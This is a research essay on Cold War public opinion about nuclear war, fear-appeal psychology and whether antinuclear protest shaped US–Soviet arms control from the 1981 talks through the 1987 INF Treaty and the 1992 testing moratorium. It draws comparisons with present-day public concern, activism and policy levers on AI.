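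Powell collected 69 polls on the country's main problem and found that economic worries outranked nuclear war in every year from 1982 to 1994. In December 1983, weeks after *The Day After*, 18% named nuclear war or a related issue and 52% named the economy. But the Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy* (1985) reported a poll that January in which nuclear war narrowly led unemployment as the chief concern, 26% to 24%. In 1982, unemployment had led 46% to 17%. The chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, who presented the results, said that worrying about being vaporized "depends on whether your stomach is full or empty."

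The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to, because Powell counted inflation and other economic complaints together with unemployment. The figures also suggest that nuclear war could become more salient when people found jobs, even if film-makers and scientists did nothing to draw attention to it.

### Numb, trusting or realistic

Robert Lifton, a psychiatrist who had interviewed survivors in Hiroshima, used the term "psychic numbing" for a reduced capacity to feel in the face of mass death. He came to think the wider public suffered from it too. Newsweek's finding that 47% of respondents said they put nuclear war out of their minds seems to support his view.

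But numbing is very hard to test, because people who say they aren't frightened can be called numb, so either answer counts as evidence that the bomb disturbs them. Fiske suspected that researchers who thought about nuclear war all day were assuming that everyone else felt the same alarm and must be hiding it. People can also choose not to dwell on a threat without being numb to it. A milder version of Lifton's idea has some support. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut study, found that denial and people's sense of power over political events both directly affected their intentions to act.

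Trust in experts explains political inaction in the 1940s and 1950s better than in the 1980s. In 1946 people told interviewers that the government and the scientists would take care of the bomb, and Withey's respondents relied on the armed forces. By 1982 far fewer people thought the military could protect them, and protests had grown much larger, as one would expect if trust had kept people from acting. Yet most people still did nothing, so trust can't have been the only obstacle.

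Worry about nuclear war rarely became political action partly because most people do nothing about most political issues. Fiske points out that they rarely do more than vote, if they vote at all. By that standard the freeze campaign was remarkably successful, and the inaction of those who didn't join needs no explanation specific to nuclear war. People did little more in private. Surveys up to 1968 found that Americans approved of government planning to protect them from an attack but had not taken the precautions that civil defense officials recommended for their own homes. Hardly anyone acted unless a crisis seemed imminent or extremely likely.

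Low political efficacy is the explanation with the most evidence. Studies repeatedly found that people who thought citizens could influence nuclear policy were more likely to act or to say they would. Fiske argued that inaction wasn't irrational if people were right that their own efforts would make no difference. But taking part can also create confidence. Someone who goes to a first meeting with a neighbor and finds two hundred people there may come home believing that citizens can influence policy, and a survey taken afterward would make it look as if the belief had come first.

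People seldom thought about nuclear war, doubted they could help prevent it, and took little part in politics generally. Together, these seem enough to explain what the surveys found. Researchers at the time didn't design studies that could properly separate these causes, and later researchers haven't filled the gap. For *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) searched more than 18,000 records and found 256 suitable articles published since the Cold War. They describe renewed interest but not yet a coherent field. Fiske, who published her own review forty years earlier, is a co-author.

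### Activists and survivalists

In a 1983 study, Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, who built shelters and stored food. The table combines their results with others that Fiske reviewed.

| | Most people | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is nuclear war? | Fairly unlikely | Studies disagree | Fairly likely |
| Can citizens help prevent it? | Probably not | Yes | No |
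| Could I survive it? | No | No | Yes |
| How much do they worry? | Seldom | More than most, in some studies | Little |

Unlike most people, activists and survivalists thought they could do something about nuclear war. Whether they thought a war could be prevented or survived determined what they did. Survivalists tended to blame historical forces for nuclear war, while activists blamed governments and thought citizens had a duty to stop them. Surprisingly, survivalists also felt they had little control over their lives in general, even though they had dug their own shelters.

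Many of the people counted as activists had only written to a member of Congress or given some money. Activists thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day, pictured it more concretely than other people did, and had friends and relatives who approved of their activism. Their opinions on policy were only somewhat stronger than the average American's. They also tended to be active on other issues, so antinuclear groups were partly recruiting people who would have joined some cause anyway.

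Studies of teenagers cast doubt on the idea that fear makes people feel helpless. In a 1984 survey of over a thousand Toronto students, those who feared nuclear war almost every day were more likely than the others to think they could influence politics. Beardslee describes similar results from Finland, where young people who were confident that they could help prevent war were more anxious than those who were not. The students who reported no fear expressed the most helplessness.

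Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman, who studied American high school seniors, distinguished concern, which meant worrying often about nuclear war, from despair, which meant expecting annihilation and doubting that humanity would pull through. Other researchers had combined the two, but Powell recounts that they were uncorrelated. Concerned students were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while despairing students were less so. Convincing an audience that the end is coming may therefore produce less political action than getting them to worry about it regularly.

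### Fear and an effective response

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published an experiment on fear appeals, messages that try to change behavior by describing a threat. They gave high school students one of three illustrated lectures on dental hygiene. The lecture with pictures of diseased mouths and warnings of blindness and cancer worried students the most, but a week later those who had heard the mildest lecture reported the greatest improvement in how they cared for their teeth. Janis and Feshbach suggested that people who are left frightened try to ignore or play down the threat.

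Later experiments shifted attention from the amount of fear to what the audience could do about the danger. In 1965 Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus. The frightening version strengthened students' intentions to get a shot, but few went to the clinic unless they also received a campus map and a request to work out when they could go. About 28% of students who received these went, compared with 3% of those who received only a booklet. The practical instructions didn't work without a warning about tetanus.

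Kim Witte brought such findings together in a 1992 model. People first judge whether a threat is serious and likely to affect them, and if they think it isn't, they ignore the message. If they think it is, they consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger. Otherwise they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

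Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, show that fear appeals work better when people feel able to respond effectively, but differ on whether this is essential. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and two colleagues concluded in 2013 that threats change behavior only when people feel able to respond. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues analyzed 248 samples with over 27,000 people and found that fear appeals had a modest positive effect on average. Messages that told people they could respond effectively worked better, but those that didn't still had some effect. The team found no conditions under which fear reliably backfired, so Janis and Feshbach's result now looks like an exception.

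Most of these experiments concerned health, and their results may not apply as well to political action. A tetanus shot protects a student whatever other students do, but a letter to Congress achieves little unless thousands of other people write too, and if they succeed, people who wrote nothing benefit just as much. The student also has good evidence that the shot works, while nobody could promise that a freeze would prevent a war. Tannenbaum's team also found that fear worked better for things people had to do only once, so it may have helped more with getting people to vote for a freeze in a referendum than with keeping a local group going for five years.

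A few researchers did test the theory on nuclear war. Sharon Wolf, Larry Gregory and Walter Stephan found that people were more likely to intend to become active if they thought a war would be terrible and probable, believed that political action could work, and felt capable of taking part. In the Connecticut experiment, arousing fear increased activism among women and reduced it among men. Tannenbaum's team found that appeals to fear worked better on audiences with more women, though neither result explains why.

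Fiske advised campaigners to pair frightening messages with actions that people would find both effective and possible. This is sensible advice, but the evidence that it works in politics comes mostly from correlations and stated intentions. Campaigners also had to compete with other responses to fear. Kennedy's 1961 speech about shelters offered one, and the survivalists had chosen a similar one.

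### Concern and action on AI

Americans' stated concern about AI looks either stable or rising fast, depending on the question. Pew found in June 2025 that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and the figure in 2026 was 52%. But the share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026. Neither question mentioned catastrophe. Pew also let respondents say they were equally concerned and excited, so someone who became much more worried and also more excited could still give the same answer.

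AI still ranks low among people's priorities. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's 2026 survey put it among their top two issues. At the end of 1983, 18% of respondents named nuclear war or a related problem as the country's main concern. The questions were too different for an exact comparison, but AI clearly ranked lower, especially since Jain's respondents could choose two issues.

Pollsters have asked much less often whether people think they can influence what happens. In a survey that Pew published in April 2025, 59% of Americans said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. This only partly measures political efficacy, since someone who can't avoid a chatbot at the bank might still expect Congress to listen to her. A closer measure from the same survey is that 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Americans in 1946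 could leave the bomb to the government because they trusted it, but most Americans in 2025 didn't have that reason to ignore AI.

Few people have protested about AI catastrophe, though the number is growing fast. Several dozen demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, and in 2026 hundreds marched in London and about 150 in San Francisco. Many more have signed statements, including 50,000 who endorsed a ban on superintelligence within weeks in October 2025. But signing takes only a minute, and most signers may never do anything else.

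Americans have been much more active against data centers, the buildings that house AI's computers. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted 142 groups in 24 states by March 2025 and estimated that opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects in under a year. Residents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and noise rather than extinction. They could also go to the next meeting of a county board that had the power to refuse a permit.

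## Did antinuclear movements change arms control?

People who opposed nuclear missiles in the 1980s had to influence both the American and Soviet governments, and the Soviet Union held no free elections. They seem to have made the Reagan administration negotiate sooner than it wanted to and make offers it might not otherwise have made. They could not stop NATO from deploying new missiles in 1983, and the 1987 treaty that removed those missiles owed at least as much to Mikhail Gorbachev and to Reagan's own views as to the protests. The best evidence for the campaigners' influence is the end of American nuclear testing in 1992, although most of them had stopped marching years earlier.

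### What would count as evidence

Precise dates can rule out protests as the cause of arms talks if they show that officials had decided on the talks before the crowds gathered. The setting in which an official gave his reasons also matters, because a president gains by telling voters that he has listened to them but has less reason to pretend in a closed meeting. Memoirs and interviews fall somewhere in between, because retired officials know how events turned out.

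Governments can reach arms control agreements without large protests. The superpowers signed SALT II in 1979 without a mass movement demanding it, and they signed START I, which cut long-range weapons, in 1991, years after the freeze campaign peaked. Protest might still make agreements more likely, and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (1998) concluded in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* that it did. He analyzed American decisions about entering talks on long-range weapons and found that protest was a significant source of decisions to seek them. There were only a few such decisions in four decades, so his case studies probably deserve more weight than his statistics.

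### How the public could reach a negotiator

Drawing on his earlier research, Knopf (2018) argues in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* that protest matters most before negotiations begin. It can make a government "do something", or push one subject to the top of the agenda, as protests over fallout did with nuclear testing in the 1950s. Once serious bargaining starts, outsiders have little influence over the details, though they can help again when the Senate votes on a treaty.

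Antinuclear movements could influence arms control most obviously through elections and Congress, since voters can threaten to vote a president out and legislators can refuse him money. They could also work through allied governments. Knopf (1993), in *Beyond two-level games*, added allies to a theory in which a negotiator bargains with a foreign government and with politicians at home at the same time. In the 1980s Washington needed European governments, which depended on their voters' support, to accept its missiles.

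In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, the historian Lawrence Wittner makes the largest claims for the movement's influence. He interviewed former Reagan officials and concluded that they made disarmament a priority because of public pressure, some of which reached them through Congress, U.S. allies and Gorbachev.

In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista examines the Soviet side, where voters had no influence. He argues that scientists and physicians who met across the Cold War divide, at Pugwash for example, supplied ideas that Soviet leaders later adopted. In a favorable review of the book, Abrams (2001) stresses that officials listened to these people because they were credible experts. Evangelista's argument partly answers the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which criticizes disarmament activism and points out that such activism is much more likely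 to affect democracies than dictatorships. Dictatorships are harder to reach, but a dictator has fewer people to persuade once he likes an idea.

### Talks sooner than planned

Reagan's officials wanted to delay arms talks until they had modernized the American arsenal. Eugene Rostow, who headed the government's arms control agency, called the country's experience with the SALT treaties "painful and unsatisfactory". Yet talks on intermediate-range missiles opened in November 1981, and talks on long-range weapons in June 1982.

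NATO had made the earlier talks hard to avoid. Its 1979 decision combined a threat to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Europe with an offer to negotiate. In May 1981 the allies got Secretary of State Alexander Haig to agree to begin talks by the end of the year. The huge demonstration in Bonn came five months later, so it can't explain the date. But opposition was already growing, and European leaders could defend the missiles at home only if someone was trying to negotiate them away. Kenneth Adelman, Rostow's successor, told Wittner that the West European governments "were nervous about their public, scared to death."

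The freeze campaign fits the timing of the second talks much better. Reagan presented his arms control proposal for long-range weapons on May 9, 1982, two months after the Vermont town meetings and the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution. Robert McFarlane, who ran the White House effort against the freeze, later said that the administration needed money from Congress for its missiles, and to get it "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name." He had spent a year trying to defeat the movement, so he had little reason to exaggerate its influence. Reagan would presumably have opened talks eventually, so the campaign's achievement was to make them start sooner.

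Congress also paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted. Protest was one reason, but nobody could find a convincing way to base the missile so that it would survive an attack, and ranchers and Mormon leaders in Utah and Nevada didn't want it on their land. George Shultz, who replaced Haig in 1982, admitted that "given the political climate" the United States could not keep pace with the Soviet Union in such weapons, so he concluded that it should push hard for a treaty.

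### The zero option

On November 18, 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the planned deployment of Pershing and cruise missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types, which were already in place. That evening Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the British activist Mary Kaldor, "we got the idea from your banners", meaning those rejecting both sides' missiles.

Burt was joking over a drink, and the West German government had been pressing for the same thing. But Reagan wrote that the proposal "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who devised it, recalled having trouble with his superior, Caspar Weinberger, who "was afraid the Soviets would accept it." Another arms control official, Thomas Graham, told Wittner that the purpose was to make the negotiations fail so that the missiles could be deployed.

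Stanley Riveles, who discussed Wittner's work at the Wilson Center and drew on his own experience, also called the zero option a ploy to win over public opinion. He objected to Wittner's picture of officials as "beleaguered" and "apprehensive", arguing that they had plenty of freedom to act and were influencing the public themselves. The two accounts are compatible, since the administration would hardly have needed a ploy if nobody had been protesting. It then had to stand by the offer, and in 1987 Shultz thought going back on it would be "political dynamite".

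### Opinion on military spending turned first

American opinion on military spending changed sharply in these years, though the protesters may not have caused the change. In *Red in the Morning*, the sociologist Tom Smith reports the answers to a question that the General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey, had asked in the same words since 1973.

| Year | Share who wanted more military spending |
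|---|---|
| 1973 | 12% |
| 1978 | 29% |
| 1980 | Over 60% |
| 1982 | About half the 1980 level |
| 1985 | 15% |

The interviews took place in late winter and spring, so support for more military spending had already halved before the Central Park rally in June 1982 and before many Americans had heard of the freeze campaign. Smith's simpler explanation is that people wanted more spending after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran, got it, and decided it was enough. Military spending rose from 4.9% of national output in 1979 to 6.6% in 1985. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1986 Chicago Council Survey* supports him. It found that most people thought the United States was at least as strong as the Soviet Union, and that few wanted either an increase or a cut in spending.

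The protests may have contributed to the later part of the decline, but they mostly benefited from it. It also helped members of Congress who wanted to vote against a missile. Congress had also responded to public opinion when it favored the Pentagon. The political scientist Larry Bartels estimated in 1991 that the public mood of 1980 had added about $17 billion to the 1982 military budget.

Meanwhile, Americans' support for negotiation grew, even as they liked the Soviet Union less. A president who offered talks from a position of strength was giving most voters what they wanted. According to Smith, support for major efforts to reach nuclear agreements with Moscow rose from 58% in 1975 to 71% in 1984. In the Chicago survey, 80% favored arms control agreements in 1986, and 67% still wanted an immediate mutual freeze.

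### The missiles that went in anyway

More than a million people demonstrated across Western Europe in October 1983. The missiles they opposed began to arrive in Britain and West Germany the next month. Earlier that year, voters in both countries had re-elected governments that supported deployment.

The Dutch government could not count on a majority in parliament, so it put off its decision on hosting NATO cruise missiles until 1985. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was signed in 1987, before any missiles reached the Netherlands. Denmark's parliament made its government attach so many reservations to NATO statements that people called the practice "footnote policy". West Germany had bigger demonstrations than either country but a secure parliamentary majority for the missiles, which suggests that parliamentary support mattered more than the size of the protests.

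Protest changed how the United States negotiated. In July 1982 its chief negotiator, Paul Nitze, took an informal "walk in the woods" with his Soviet counterpart and suggested giving up the Pershings if Moscow reduced its SS-20s. Both governments rejected the deal. By March 1983 Shultz had persuaded Reagan to set aside the zero option and propose equal numbers. He explained that Europeans would accept the missiles only if they believed "there was an honest-to-God negotiation going on". The protesters had obtained a more flexible American position, but Shultz was using it to get the missiles deployed.

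### Reagan's softer line and Able Archer

On January 16, 1984, Reagan told the Soviet Union that the two countries had common interests and that he supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms." Wittner thinks the failed talks and the demonstrations had rattled Reagan and Shultz. Reagan also faced an election that year, and Richard Wirthlin, who planned his campaign, said that fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability" for him.

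But Reagan had held these views for years. Beth Fischer, in a chapter of *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), describes a letter he drafted in 1981 to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in which he wrote of a world without nuclear weapons. Haig thought the letter naive and persuaded him not to send it. Fischer once argued that Reagan reversed his policy in 1983 and 1984, but she now thinks his aims were more consistent. Reagan had also met the Soviet ambassador privately in February 1983, before the worst tension of that year. Jack Matlock, who drafted the January speech, says officials recruited him months earlier because "the president's decided it's time to negotiate with the Soviets."

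A rival explanation for Reagan's turn towards arms control is that a war scare frightened him. In early November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, reported that Moscow had been looking for signs of a surprise attack. American intelligence analysts decided in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not really expected war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board disagreed, and thought the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles has since argued that Soviet leaders knew it was an exercise.

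What Reagan knew, and when, matters more for explaining his policy than what Moscow believed. His diary shows that by November 18 he was worried that the Soviets feared an attack. But the main British and American assessments of the scare reached Washington in the spring of 1984, after the speech. Able Archer may have strengthened his new approach, but it does not explain well how that approach began.

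*Can anybody hear us?* (Brunet and Fryers, 2023) treats *The Day After* as one influence among many, and the antinuclear movement was another. Knopf thinks the freeze campaign helped to "tease out" Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons. That seems about right, since protest gave Reagan a political reason to act on his unusual opinions against the advice of nearly everyone who worked for him.

### Why the 1987 treaty happened

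The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It required the two countries to destroy 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles by 1991. That was only 3 or 4% of their nuclear arsenals, and they could keep the warheads.

George H. W. Bush gave the usual conservative explanation in 1992: "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd". The best evidence for it is Gorbachev's description of the Pershing II as "a pistol held to our head". The missile could reach Soviet targets in less than fifteen minutes. If the protesters had won in 1983, the United States would have had no Pershings to trade for the SS-20s. But deployment first led Soviet negotiators to walk out, and the pressure produced no results until Moscow had a different leader. According to Fischer, Soviet leaders already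 wanted to end the arms race for military and financial reasons, and Reagan's missile defense program made it harder for Gorbachev to overcome his own hard-liners.

Soviet economic weakness explains why Gorbachev wanted calmer relations. It doesn't explain as well why he gave up these particular missiles, which were a small part of military spending. He had also come to think of nuclear weapons as a danger to everyone. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all of them by 2000.

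Until early 1987, Gorbachev refused to sign any agreement on intermediate-range missiles unless Reagan limited missile defense. He dropped that condition in February. Notes from a Politburo meeting record him telling colleagues that this "will be our response to the state of public opinion around the world." This is the best single piece of evidence for Wittner's view, because Gorbachev was speaking privately to people who didn't need to hear it. But he may have meant that he wanted to win over Western opinion, not that he was giving in to it.

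Scientists had made it easier for Gorbachev to stop making arms cuts conditional on limits to Reagan's missile defense. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes a committee of Soviet scientists that exchanged visits with the Federation of American Scientists. The committee advised the Soviet government not to copy Reagan's system, because simple countermeasures would cost much less. At a Moscow forum in February 1987, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued for dropping the condition. Soviet experts had studied such defenses and already knew their weaknesses, so the American contacts probably reinforced their advice more than they inspired it.

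Reagan needed a success by then, because his officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and used the money to arm rebels in Nicaragua. Margaret Thatcher and Helmut Kohl both disliked the treaty. The Soviet Union wanted Kohl to give up West Germany's 72 older Pershing missiles as well, and he reluctantly agreed, partly because he knew German voters and most members of parliament wanted a deal. Kohl's concession is an exception to Knopf's rule that the public has little influence on details.

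The historians in Gassert and colleagues' book disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. Tapio Juntunen sees widespread agreement that the movement decisively influenced NATO, while Claudia Kemper thinks arguments over who can claim the treaty are unproductive. An American who addressed a German Green Party conference after the agreement recalls in The Nation that many delegates were confused, because they had lost the fight over deployment and didn't see the treaty as their achievement.

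### The end of American testing

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Reagan declined to join him. The two countries still hadn't settled their old dispute over inspections, and American opponents of a test ban argued that the Soviet Union could muffle underground explosions in huge caverns.

In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, proposed that his organization and the Soviet Academy of Sciences monitor nuclear test sites in each other's countries. The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who advised Gorbachev, got his government's approval over a weekend. On July 9 American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan to set up three stations around the main Soviet test site. Their instruments could record higher frequencies than earthquake studies normally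 use, which makes it easier to tell a small explosion from an earthquake.

A month later the House of Representatives voted to halt all but the smallest American tests if the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate took six more years to act. In October 1992 President Bush signed a law that suspended testing and required negotiations for a complete ban. He opposed these terms, but Congress had attached them to a spending bill that also paid for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, and the election was a month away.

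The collapse of the Soviet Union explains why Congress had the votes in 1992 and not in 1986, but it doesn't fully explain the law, since the Bush administration still wanted to test. Von Hippel and his co-authors took part in these events and may overrate their own role, but the dates of the stations and the votes are on public record.

The Soviet public could also influence nuclear policy once Gorbachev had stopped arresting activists. After a test in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas in February 1989, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov started a movement that drew huge crowds and forced the authorities to cancel most of that year's planned tests. The test site closed in August 1991.

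### The cases compared

| Case | Evidence of public influence | Main route | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range talks open, 1981 | Partial | Allied governments | NATO's 1979 offer to negotiate |
| Long-range talks open, 1982 | Strong on timing | Congress and elections | Reagan would have negotiated later |
| Zero option, 1981 | Strong, though officials meant to weaken the protests | Allied governments | Reagan's own wish for deep cuts |
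| Deployment of missiles, 1983 | Weak, except for the Dutch delay | Parliaments | Not applicable |
| Reagan's softer line, 1984 | Partial | Elections | Reagan's existing views; fear of accidental war |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Partial | Ideas taken up by leaders | Gorbachev's aims; pressure from the Pershings |
| Testing moratorium, 1992 | Strong for scientists and lobbyists, partial for mass protest | Congress and contacts among scientists | End of the Cold War |

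### How long the gains lasted

The INF Treaty ended on August 2, 2019, after the United States accused Russia of developing a missile the treaty banned. Gassert and colleagues recall only a brief outcry in Europe, where people were more worried about migration and the climate.

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026. Days earlier, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had urged both governments to keep to its central limits. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the two largest nuclear arsenals.

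The testing moratorium has held up better than either treaty. The complete test ban that the 1992 law called for was ready in 1996 but has never taken effect, because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Von Hippel and colleagues report that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has still observed the ban since 1998, though American officials have accused Russia and China of conducting very small tests.

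The cuts to nuclear arsenals have also outlasted the agreements. Military stockpiles hold less than a sixth as many warheads as they did in 1985, and a country that leaves a treaty still has to spend years and a lot of money replacing what it destroyed.

### Which routes exist for AI policy

Congress has responded to public pressure on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure meant to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups had campaigned against it. They talked mostly about children, artists and states' rights, so the vote is weak evidence of how Congress would respond to fear of extinction. Few voters rank AI among their main concerns, so politicians have less reason to fear losing votes over it than they had over nuclear war in 1984.

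Allied governments have some leverage. Making the most advanced computer chips requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, much as the missiles of 1983 needed Dutch soil. So far, though, Washington has been the one applying pressure, urging the Dutch to restrict sales to China. There is no well-documented case of an allied public pushing the United States toward limits on AI. American and Chinese officials did sign the same statement about AI's dangers at Britain's 2023 summit, but the idea for the summit came from the prime minister rather than from British voters.

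President Biden adopted experts' ideas in his 2023 executive order on AI, but his successor revoked it. Reagan's treaty was harder to undo because the Senate had approved it and the missiles had been destroyed.

From 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing also brought together American and Chinese specialists to discuss military AI. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody has shown that the specialists brought this about, though they had worked on the problem for years. They have not yet done anything like the monitoring in Kazakhstan. As far as is publicly known, no private group of scientists from either country has installed instruments at a data center in the other.
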